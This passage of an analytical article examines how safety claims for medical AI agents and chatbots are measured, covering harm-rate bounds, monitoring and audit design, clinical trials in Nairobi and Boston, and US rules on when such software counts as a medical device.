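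The interval for minor harm, 0.06% to 0.11%, is also consistent with somewhat fewer calls. Allowing for rounding, the final version probably had between 50,000 and 65,000 calls.

For 60,000 test calls, the upper limit is 3/60,000, or 5 severe harms per 100,000 calls. Over 250 million comparable interactions, that rate would mean 12,500 severe harms. The true number could be zero, but the test calls alone can't rule out 12,500.

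The absence of potentially severe or fatal errors in the final version's calls is still good evidence of improvement. For an early version, Mukherjee and colleagues report potential severe harm in 0.33% of cases and a risk of death in 0.05%. The intervals around these rates imply a sample of about 13,000 calls, or roughly 43 cases of potential severe harm and seven with a risk of death. At the same rates, 60,000 calls to the final version would have produced about 200 and 30 such cases. Finding none is very unlikely to be chance, provided that the clinicians kept presenting situations of similar difficulty.

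A larger n would lower the limit. The August release doesn't include the number of calls, out of 775,000, that tested the latest versions. On a generous reading, all 468,000 calls made since the Polaris 3.0 study count, and none contained severe harm. The limit would then be 6.4 per million, or about 1,600 severe harms in 250 million interactions. But those calls would cover several versions of the software, and only a small share might have tested the newest one, so a fault in that version might not have shown up.

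The formula also assumes that each call is an independent chance for something to go wrong. The 6,234 clinicians in the original count made about 49 calls each, and a nurse who finds a good way to play a confused patient will probably use it again. If 60,000 calls covered only 300 different situations, 200 times each, the testers would have tested those 300 thoroughly and no others. If the 300 were a random sample of all situations, a clean result would still allow harm in up to 1% of situations (3/300).

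### When the first reviewer misses the harm

If the clinicians who make the calls notice only a share s of severe harms, the limit rises to 3/(n × s). With 60,000 calls and s = 50%, the limit doubles to 10 per 100,000, or up to 25,000 harms in 250 million comparable interactions.

The company could estimate s by having other clinicians listen to some of the recordings without knowing which calls their colleagues had flagged. Suppose the callers flag 40 real errors in these recordings, the listeners find 50, and 20 errors are on both lists. The callers found 20 of the listeners' 50 errors, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all errors, the recordings contain about 100 errors. The true total is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to notice.

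The formula also applies to the company's claim of zero serious harm in more than 250 million live interactions. If the company learned of every serious harm, the limit would be about 3 in 250 million. If it learned of only one in 1,000, the limit would be about 3,000 in 250 million. A patient who bleeds after wrong advice about warfarin may never connect the bleeding with a call the week before, and the emergency department has little reason to ask about it. The claim therefore depends on how reliably the company finds out about harm, and the release gives no figures on that.

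### Why test calls and interactions differ

The estimated limit of 12,500 severe harms assumes that interactions resemble test calls, and many probably don't. Mukherjee and colleagues mention both more than 115 million interactions and more than 10 million real patient calls. If calls make up the same share of the 250 million interactions, there were about 22 million calls, and the limit falls to about 1,100 severe harms.

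Results from WellSpan Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and Maryland, support the same conclusion. Its agent tried to reach 11,000 patients with normal mammogram results. It connected with 5,019 of them and completed a conversation with 2,734, or 24.9% of those it tried to reach.

Live patients can also be harder to help than clinicians in a test, because clinicians know which symptoms matter. A test call ends when the nurse hangs up, so it doesn't cover what a real patient may do next, such as act on half of what she heard and call back two days later.

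*Built For Trust* claims that more than 200 million live interactions confirm the results of simulated testing, but the page gives no harm rate for either live or test calls. To support the claim, the company would need to publish both rates, using the same grades, the same kind of reviewer and a similar mix of topics.

### OpenAI's two measurements

OpenAI faces the same problem with far more users and a wider range of questions. In its June 2026 comparison of answers from physicians and models, a panel of physicians judged the answers on accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness for a health decision. GPT‑5.5 Instant's answers were less likely than those of physicians or older models to miss warning signs, leave out a referral or fail to ask for missing information.

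These are the right things to count, because a missed warning sign can lead directly to under-triage. But OpenAI leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the size of the advantage. It doesn't say how many conversations the 3,500 reviewed responses covered, how many physicians wrote answers, or whether the panel knew which answers came from a person. It also gives no rate for missed warning signs, so "fewer" could mean a drop from 10% to 2% or from 1% to 0.9%.

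A comparison of 3,500 responses is large enough to detect common faults. If they came in equal numbers from the physicians and four models, there were 700 from each. Even if GPT‑5.5 Instant had missed no emergencies in its 700, its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.43% under the 3/n rule. The physicians' result is a fair standard for written answers but a poor one for medical care, because they had to write to strangers without an examination or a follow-up question, which is not how most physicians work.

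OpenAI also uses automated monitors to check ChatGPT's health responses for factual problems in ordinary use. The share of responses with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months. GPT‑5.5 Instant was released in May, within or close to that period, so the new model may well explain much of the fall.

The text does not include a starting rate. If the monitors had originally flagged 10% of responses, they would still flag 2.9%, or 29 million per billion. If they had flagged 0.1%, they would still flag 290,000 per billion. Both numbers would be large in practice, since OpenAI reports billions of health messages a week, but the first would be much more concerning.

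OpenAI also does not report how many errors the monitors miss. Suppose the true error rate halved, from 2% to 1%, but the monitors caught only 46% of errors instead of 80%, because the new model's mistakes sound more plausible. Flags would fall from 1.6% to 0.46% of responses, which is also a drop of 71%. Physicians could check for this by reading a random sample of unflagged responses from before and after the change.

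Factual problems are also different from harm. A wrong approval date for a vaccine is a factual problem but hurts nobody. An answer that explains five harmless causes of a stiff neck and leaves out meningitis could hurt a patient even if it contains no false statement.

### Finding bad calls after release

Bhimani reports that more than 95% of Hippocratic AI's patient calls run on "auto-pilot", presumably with no staff on the line. The company therefore has to find most mistakes afterwards. Mukherjee and colleagues describe automated raters for this purpose. These are language models trained on clinicians' labels, and they score every call.

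Scoring every call solves the problem of scale, but the raters have limits. The paper lists tone, empathy, coherence, depth of clarification and adherence to policy among the things they assess, but not the correctness of medical advice. A high score may therefore mean only that the agent was polite and kept to its script. The raters also have no examples of mistakes the clinicians never labelled.

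When dangerous advice is rare, most flagged calls can also be false alarms. Suppose 50 of a million calls contain dangerous advice, and a rater flags 90% of these and 1% of the others. It flags about 10,045 calls, of which 45 are dangerous, and misses five dangerous calls. Clinicians have to listen to about 223 flagged calls for each dangerous one they find. If a call lasts 9.5 minutes, the average the company gave for Polaris 3.0, listening to the flagged calls takes nearly 1,600 hours, compared with about 158,000 hours for all million calls.

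Auditors can find what the raters miss only by checking calls that the raters passed. The company audited a random 2.5% of live calls but checked only the forms the agent had filled in, so the audit doesn't show whether the advice was right.

Suppose the company audited advice in the same way and ten calls in a month were faulty. Each has a 2.5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. About 91 calls would have to be faulty for that chance to reach 90%. If the auditors recognise only 60% of faults, the chance of finding any of the ten falls to 14%. The audit would therefore most likely find nothing that month, despite the ten faulty calls.

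Auditors can improve their chances of finding faulty calls by focusing on those with recorded symptoms. At the rate the company reported, 100,000 scheduling calls would include 2,740 with symptoms, and a 2.5% audit covers 2,500 calls. If the auditors use 2,000 of these to review calls with recorded symptoms, they hear 73% of that group. If all ten faulty calls are in that group, the auditors are almost certain to hear at least one.

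That plan relies on the system to detect symptoms. If it missed the symptom in all ten faulty calls, those calls are among the other 97,260, of which the auditors hear only 500. The chance of hearing even one faulty call drops to 5%, compared with 22% in a purely random audit. A company therefore needs both kinds of audit, and the random part has to be large enough to catch failures of the software that sorts the calls.

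The last part of the company's monitoring is incident review. Staff go through transcripts, escalation logs, incident reports and confirmed safety events, and use what they learn to change the checks and the rules for escalation. This works well for a complaint such as "your agent told my mother to keep taking her blood thinner", because a reviewer can find the call, trace the error and search for similar calls. But a review of reported incidents can't show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported.

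### Testing each new version

A measured harm rate applies only to the version of the software that was tested. When Hippocratic AI replaces the primary model, an earlier count of zero harms is still encouraging, because much of the design stays the same, but n in the 3/n rule restarts at zero. Even a change to the speech recogniser could introduce new errors in recognising drug names.

A full retest of 60,000 calls, at 9.5 minutes each, takes 9,500 hours. If a nurse costs $50 an hour, that comes to $475,000, not counting the cost of reviewing the calls. A company that updates its model every six months or so can reasonably afford this for each update. To lower the limit to one severe harm per million calls, the company would need 3 million calls without a severe harm. Those would take 475,000 hours and cost nearly $24 million, which is probably too much to spend on each update.

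Simulated patients can extend the testing cheaply. In the method Mukherjee described for Polaris 2.0, the team first listed combinations of drugs, lab results and conditions. For each combination, it wrote remarks a patient might make, for example that he had taken a certain number of Advil 20 minutes ago. A language model then played the patient and worked these remarks into a conversation, and nurses marked the agent's replies as right or wrong. The company can test an old and a new version on the same situations to quickly find any that the old one handled but the new one fails. However, the list contains only situations the team thought of.

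One pass through the list isn't enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports on an experiment led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, with 20 open models and 601 written cases. When the researchers ran the same case ten times, all ten answers fell in the same category in 80.4% of these sets. In the rest, the answers varied, sometimes between safe and potentially harmful. The models chose from set options, and Polaris was not one of the models tested, so its rate could be quite different.

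If a version gives a dangerous answer to one situation 10% of the time, it has a 90% chance of passing a single run and a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. Testers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. For situations that could kill someone, such as the case of Mary's leg, a company should run the test many times and fail the version if any answer is dangerous.

Because the clinicians' test calls also help train the models, a retest needs situations the company has never used for training. An outside group could keep these secret and change them after each release.

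### What happened to the patient

All of these methods judge what the agent said during the call, so they miss what the patient does afterwards. If the agent correctly tells a man to stop his blood thinner before a procedure, he may stop the wrong tablet. If it wrongly tells him to keep taking it, his daughter may read the hospital's leaflet and correct the mistake. Reviewers would grade the first call as correct and the second as harmful, although the patient would be in danger only after the first.

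A call with no complaint is just as hard to interpret. Suppose Mary hears the advice about salt, thanks the agent and hangs up. She may be fine, or she may collapse that evening. The recording is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who grades it "no harm" is predicting that she will be fine.

The company needs the hospital's records to learn what happened, but comparing totals won't reveal rare harms. Suppose the agent calls 100,000 elderly patients, and 2% would go to an emergency department within a week anyway. That is 2,000 visits, and chance will typically move the number up or down by about 44. If the agent's advice sends five more people there, the total will still look normal.

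A more practical method is for clinicians to listen to the calls of the roughly 2,000 patients who went to an emergency department and judge whether the advice could have contributed to the visit. They would hear only 2% of all calls, but these would include all five patients whom the advice had sent there. A random 2% audit would include at least one of the five less than 10% of the time. The method would need prompt admissions data from the hospital, as well as insurance claims and death records, because an ambulance may take a patient to a different hospital, or the patient may die at home.

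## What trials and independent tests have found

Company tests mostly assess what a model said. Other researchers, some of them working with the companies, have also checked models' advice against real medical records, watched a model talk to real patients and counted treatment failures. Their studies cover systems from OpenAI and Google, not Hippocratic AI's agents, so they are only indirect evidence about automated calls. They are better evidence of how much patients benefit from a model's skill.

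### Emergencies in written cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested whether it directs people to the right level of care. According to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks*, they submitted their paper to *Nature Medicine* eight days after the launch. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine. The team entered each case in 16 variations, which changed details such as the patient's sex or race, and collected 960 answers.

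ChatGPT Health recognised typical strokes every time, but it made both of the errors that *CARE-Bench* cites, under-triage and over-triage. It under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, advising patients who needed an emergency department to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. These cases included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and impending respiratory failure. It over-triaged 64.8% of non-urgent cases. NEWSru.co.il's *ChatGPT Health занижает серьезность примерно половины экстренных медицинских случаев* gives the example of a three-day sore throat that needed only home care, for which the chatbot advised an appointment within two days.

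The 51.6% may come from very few emergencies. If every emergency contributed all 16 of its variations, as few as four would give this percentage (33 of 64 answers), though eight or 12 would also fit. With four, the chatbot could produce this result by almost always underestimating just two of them. That would still be a serious fault, but it wouldn't mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of the emergencies people bring to it.

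The chatbot also tended to give less urgent advice in borderline cases when friends or family played down the symptoms. The odds of such advice were 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). If the chance was 10% without their comments, it would rise to about 57%, with a confidence interval of 29% to 80%. Real patients often repeat what their family thinks, so this weakness could matter a good deal outside the test.

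Warnings about suicide appeared more reliably when a user had suicidal thoughts without a plan than when the user described a method. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety* quotes the senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, who called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

OpenAI welcomed the research but objected that the test did not reflect how people use the product. According to NEWSru.co.il, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is meant for a conversation with follow-up questions, and that the company was still improving it for a limited group of users. The objection is reasonable, since one more question about a patient's breathing might have changed the advice. But the written cases already contained enough information for doctors to recognise an emergency. Becker's Hospital Review also reports that the chatbot often reassured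 users even after identifying dangerous symptoms, a problem that more questions would not fix.

OpenAI says that physicians' feedback shapes ChatGPT's answers, so that feedback evidently did not prevent frequent under-triage in these cases. But the result applies to the January version, and OpenAI has since released GPT‑5.5 Instant and reported fewer missed warning signs in its own tests. Rerunning the same 960 prompts would show whether the improvement extends to these emergencies.

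Doctors also did better than the models in simulated video visits. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AI co-clinician beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports how primary care physicians compared with OpenAI's GPT-realtime and Google's AI co-clinician research system. The physicians led in all seven areas, most clearly in catching warning signs and in physical examinations, and Google's system came second. Google had no obvious reason to exaggerate the doctors' lead over its own system, so this part of the result is easier to trust.

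### Medication reviews on NHS records

Real medical records are much messier than written cases, whose authors choose what to include. The records contain old diagnoses, repeat prescriptions and test results going back decades. For *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), a team from the British government and several universities tested a model on such records. The team drew on data for 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, who averaged about 1,000 recorded events each.

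The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and anyone can download. The researchers gave it instructions but no further medical training or reference books. It had to find medication problems that needed action and propose a specific change. An experienced clinician then judged its reviews of 277 patients, whose cases ranged from simple to complex. The researchers deliberately included many patients with known prescribing risks.

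The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem, a sensitivity of 100%. It identified all the problems correctly in 121 of them, and in 71 of those 121 it also proposed the right action, so the whole review was right for only 34% of the patients with a problem. The model also correctly left alone 59 of the 71 patients without a problem. In total, 130 of the 277 reviews (46.9%) were fully correct.

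That overall figure depends heavily on how many patients in the sample needed a change. If 90% had needed none, the model would have been fully right in about 78% of cases with the same error rates. A hospital or surgery should therefore ask for the result among patients who need a change, because those are the patients the review is meant to help.

The perfect sensitivity is probably an overestimate. The clinician saw the model's findings while judging each patient, which can bias the judgement towards the model's answer. To estimate this effect, the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. It flagged previously flagged patients again in 96.4% of repeat runs, but left previously unflagged patients unflagged in only 62.9%. At those rates, a repeat run would match the model's first result 87.8% of the time, yet the clinician agreed with that result in 95.7% of cases. An independent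 second clinician would have given a better idea of what the model missed.

Most failures came from poor judgement about the patient's situation, not from wrong facts about drugs. Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures in 148 patients into five types:

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting despite uncertainty | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without asking the specialist who manages it |
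| Applying guidelines without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting every heart drug in a frail 80-year-old woman |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Mistaking two tablet strengths for a duplicate prescription |
| Factual error | 25 | Treating a heart drug as an opioid |
| Unsafe way of making a sensible change | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before arranging another |

In one case, a 56-year-old woman took ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet. The model treated this as a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, although its instructions stated that doctors commonly combine prescriptions to reach a dose. Her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides, so the advice would have cut it by a third. Adding a drug database would not have helped, because the model identified ramipril correctly but misinterpreted the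 reason for the two prescriptions.

A clinician judged that, if someone had followed the advice, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure, which involved stopping the heart drug verapamil abruptly, could have caused severe harm. These proportions may not apply to emergency calls, where a wrong answer can cause harm much faster than a poor change to a long-term prescription.

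Some of the failures may also reflect the test's design. The model had only coded records, without the doctors' free-text notes, and could not ask questions. It was instructed to recommend specific action, which may have encouraged the overconfidence. A system that could look up the notes or ask the patient's doctor might do considerably better. But patients with many conditions would probably remain difficult. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.83 for patients taking up to four medicines to 0.65 for those taking 15 or more.

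Google's personal health agent, which summarises and explains people's health data, has a similar mix of useful output and safety problems. In Google Research's *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, clinicians rated its summaries as significantly more relevant and useful than those of the underlying model. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports on a study in Nature that found safety gaps in 17% of summaries. These findings are compatible because a summary can be more useful overall and still lack a warning the patient needs. The 17% figure does not measure how many patients were harmed.

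### Real patients talk to AMIE

AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, had outscored primary care doctors in conversations with actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Google and the hospital that runs the clinic conducted the study together. Patients who had booked urgent appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand, and their doctors then received the transcript and a summary.

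This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5, a general model from 2025, without the medical fine-tuning used for the original. The team developed the model's instructions with feedback from clinical experts and refined them using simulated conversations. Halfway through the study, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Flash version because replies had become too slow. The results therefore come from two models, both of which Google has since replaced.

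A physician watched every conversation and could stop it if the patient seemed in danger or distress. None of the 100 completed conversations had to be stopped, but by the 3/n rule the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care, so the test included few emergencies that could have been missed.

The supervising physicians spoke up in three cases. One asked more about a patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected a date. A patient using the chatbot alone would not have had this help. The absence of safety stops also doesn't mean every conversation covered everything it should have.

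AMIE gave each patient a list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks after the appointment, doctors reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had attended and determined a final diagnosis for each. That diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 90% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and first in 56%. These are good results for a text chat without an examination or blood test, though a longer list is more likely to include the right answer.

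The patients' doctors had access to AMIE's list before the visit, which makes the list's accuracy harder to judge. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. If a doctor accepted a wrong suggestion from AMIE in one of these cases and the patient got better anyway, the suggestion might have counted as correct. AMIE also did well in the 46 cases with a confirming test, so this problem can't explain the whole result.

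Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. One possible reason is that a chatbot has less information than a doctor, who can examine a sore knee, for example, and may see that it doesn't need a scan.

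The 100 patients were not typical of the clinic. They had to speak English, use the clinic's online portal and own a device other than a phone, and they tended to be younger than its other urgent patients. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether talking to AMIE made anyone healthier. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a randomised trial with Included Health, an American health care provider, that would be a much better test.

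### Fewer errors in Nairobi clinics

Some of the strongest evidence that a language model can reduce errors in real care comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green sign if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns and a red alert for serious ones. The officer has to look at a red alert but can reject the advice.

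*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool between January and April 2025. The tool used GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that is now well out of date. Penda did not retrain the model, but clinicians' feedback shaped its instructions and the threshold for each colour. Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each clinic to use the tool. The two groups had 39,579 visits in total (the abstract gives 39,849).

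A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used AI Consult. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 27.8 |
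| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 13.9 |

This is a substantial improvement for a tool that leaves every decision to the clinician. It would prevent treatment errors in almost 29,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. Still, the raters found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI. Their standards may have been strict, and they often disagreed. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.22 to 0.29, compared with about 0.36 for the HealthBench physicians.

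OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. Random assignment and blind ratings reduce the risk that this distorted the results. A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 for officers without it. If an alert led an officer to write down the answer to an allergy question they had always asked, the raters would see a better history even though the patient got the same care.

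Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed a study in two Nigerian clinics to avoid this weakness. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers wrote a care plan and could then revise it after feedback from a model. Physicians who examined and treated the same patients judged both plans without knowing which was which. A physician who has seen the patient can catch a wrong diagnosis that looks convincing on paper. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions.

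Penda's patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reactions can also be a poor guide to good care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

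AI Consult also made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Across 400,000 visits a year, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add about 22,800 hours. Part of the benefit may have come from officers spending longer on difficult cases, although the AI group also made fewer treatment errors in visits of the same length.

### A randomised trial that followed patients

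Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether fewer errors in the notes mean fewer treatment failures. The trial ran in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, just after the first study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts decided which patients' treatment had failed. Some of the researchers worked for Penda, but NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which has British public funding, supported the University of Birmingham's work on the trial.

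Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The AI group had more failures but a favourable adjusted result, possibly because the groups treated different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose AI cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.8% at one clinic, and from 4% to 3.2% at another with sicker patients. If the control group has 3,000 patients at the first clinic and 1,000 at the second, its overall failure rate is 1.75%. If the AI group has 2,000 at each, its overall rate is 2.0%,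 even though AI helped at both clinics.

The officers' notes clearly improved. In the 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with AI, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher. Visits were not noticeably longer this time, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost about four cents per patient. But the trial found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the care of high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition. Officers with AI identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%).

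Better notes can leave outcomes nearly unchanged because most of these patients recover anyway. Suppose a treatment error doubles the risk of failure, and AI reduces the share of visits with an error from 57% to 49%, as in the first study. The failure rate would then fall only from 2.0% to about 1.9%, a change too small for a trial of 9,347 patients to detect reliably.

The trial might have missed a larger benefit too. Its adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If AI really lowered the failure rate by that much, from 2.0% to 1.5%, a simple comparison of this size would have about a 45% chance of producing a significant result. An 80% chance would have required about 10,800 patients in each group, and more to allow for similarities among patients of the same officer.

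There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and an independent review linked none of them to the AI tool. Among the patients analysed, 14 with the tool and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate increase in risk, as the confidence interval extends to nearly double the odds. The case reviews are therefore better evidence of safety than the comparison between the two groups.

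### Why a good answer may not help

A model's advice can help only if the user gives it the right information, understands the answer and acts on it. Suppose 80% of patients like Mary, the invented heart-failure patient, mention that only one leg is swollen, and the model tells 95% of those patients to go to hospital. Suppose also that 85% of the patients given this advice understand it, and 80% of those who understand it go. About 52% of all the patients would then reach hospital because of the model. If the model gave the right advice to every patient who mentioned the swelling, this would rise to 54%. If it instead asked questions that got 95% of patients to mention the swelling, the figure would rise to 61%, even with its advice no more accurate than before.

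Two patients had to leave the AMIE study because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health concern that their records did not list as the reason for the visit. A chatbot that relied on the records would have prepared for the wrong conversation. At Penda, three of the 12 safety reports in the first study concerned visits in which important details were missing from the notes or the patient left before care was complete. AI Consult could not have prevented those problems by giving better answers based on the information it had.

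People also can't always tell adequate medical advice from inadequate, according to evidence cited by Brodeur and colleagues. This makes an answer that mixes reassurance with a warning particularly risky. A patient who reads that breathlessness is usually harmless but sometimes needs urgent care may remember only the reassurance.

Even trained professionals often don't act on good advice. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed 195 alerts, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The experts considered the officers' response justified in 28.4% of cases. The officers should not have followed every alert, because 42 gave unsafe or inappropriate advice, but they evidently lost much of the benefit by ignoring or only partly following sound alerts.

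In Penda's first study, training and encouragement made a clear difference. During the first month, officers with AI Consult left red alerts, which mark serious problems, unresolved almost as often as officers without it, who did not see the alerts. Managers then began coaching the officers with AI Consult, showing them useful alerts and comparing their results with those of colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in this group and stayed around 40% in the group without the tool. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards.

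Penda also made the tool faster and more reliable during that first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. The early estimate is also uncertain, because its confidence interval includes no reduction. Even so, the same underlying model seems to have become much more useful once officers saw its alerts in time and took them seriously. The death of an infant with low oxygen levels illustrates the danger of the earlier arrangement. AI Consult produced several red alerts about the infant, but alerts did not always appear at that stage, and nobody could establish whether the officer had seen them.

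The AMIE study had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Doctors completed 60 surveys after appointments, and in 16 of them they reported not having had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. For those patients, even a perfect history collected by the chatbot would not have affected what the doctor knew. Patients using a chatbot at home have no doctor to read the summary or manager to follow up on an ignored warning.

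### What clinicians' feedback changed

The studies differ in how clinicians shaped the systems and in who was behind the research:

| Source | Model tested | Medical training or clinicians' feedback | Who ran or supported the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV | ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | Physicians' feedback shapes ChatGPT's answers, according to OpenAI | Mount Sinai researchers |
| Normand and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Instructions only, with no medical training for the study | British government and university researchers |
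| Brodeur and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, 2025 | Clinical experts' feedback on the instructions | Google and a Boston hospital |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o | Clinicians' feedback on instructions, alerts and timing | Penda and OpenAI, which paid |
| Agweyu and colleagues | AI Consult, April–July 2025 | The tool that Penda had developed with its clinicians | University researchers and Penda, with NIHR support |

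In the clinic studies, clinicians' reported contributions were mostly to the instructions and the way people used the system, not to the model's parameters. Early versions of AI Consult, for example, showed too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories. Penda's staff relaxed the threshold because officers could not realistically record every detail the system required, but they kept the red alert for missing vital signs. Clinicians can make and check such changes within days, whereas RLHF requires new rankings and another round of training.

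The NHS study gives a rough idea of what medical training adds on its own. In an automated comparison, MedGemma-27B scored 0.239 out of 1, while Gemma-3-27B, the general version, scored 0.196. Medical training seems to have helped, but two other general models scored higher. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.334, and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.459. The test favours gpt-oss-120b, because the correct answers came from a clinician who had seen that model's reviews. This bias matters less when comparing the two Gemma models, but neither comparison isolates the effect of clinicians' rankings.

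OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Newer models would probably make fewer of the factual errors and may handle complicated patients better. But a stronger model won't by itself make an officer read an alert or a patient mention a swollen leg, so using one in these studies could improve the model's answers more than patients' outcomes.

To measure what clinicians' rankings add, researchers would have to train two copies of the same current model, one with the rankings and one without. They would then randomly assign clinics or patients to one copy or the other and keep everything else the same. If the outcome were as rare as treatment failure at Penda, detecting even a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would require more than 21,000 patients. Detecting a difference in deaths would require far more.

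## Who answers for a safety claim in law

American law rarely requires a company to run a trial that follows patients before it sells software that talks to them. The requirements depend mainly on whether the software is a medical device, which depends on what its maker intends it to do.

### What "non-diagnostic" leaves out

US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. *General Wellness* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), quotes this definition and lists the main duties that come with it. The maker may have to register the product and notify the FDA before selling it. The maker must also follow rules on labelling and quality control, and report deaths and serious injuries that the product may have caused.

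Regulators infer a maker's intention from its product's design, labels, advertising and sales material. The same language model can therefore be a writing aid in one product and a medical device in another.

In a May 2026 release, Hippocratic AI describes its agents as "non-diagnostic" and lists chronic disease management and preventative care among their uses. "Non-diagnostic" rules out only one of the purposes in the legal definition of a medical device. The definition also covers treating and preventing disease, and the listed uses sound much like both. If an agent only passes on a doctor's instructions, the company has a good argument that the doctor is giving the advice. If the agent works out that a patient should avoid ibuprofen, the company probably needs an exemption, or a decision by the FDA not to enforce the rules.

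### The exemptions for software

In 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the device definition, including administrative tools for scheduling and billing. It also exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version only 23 days old, explains the four conditions for this exemption:

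- The software does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, a single lab result or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Software has to meet all four criteria to be exempt. The FDA states that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. A warning that two drugs interact can therefore be exempt when a pharmacist reads it on a screen, but not when an agent gives it to a patient by phone.

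Software for urgent decisions also fails the test, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The agency is concerned about automation bias, which affected clinicians' decisions even in experiments without an emergency.

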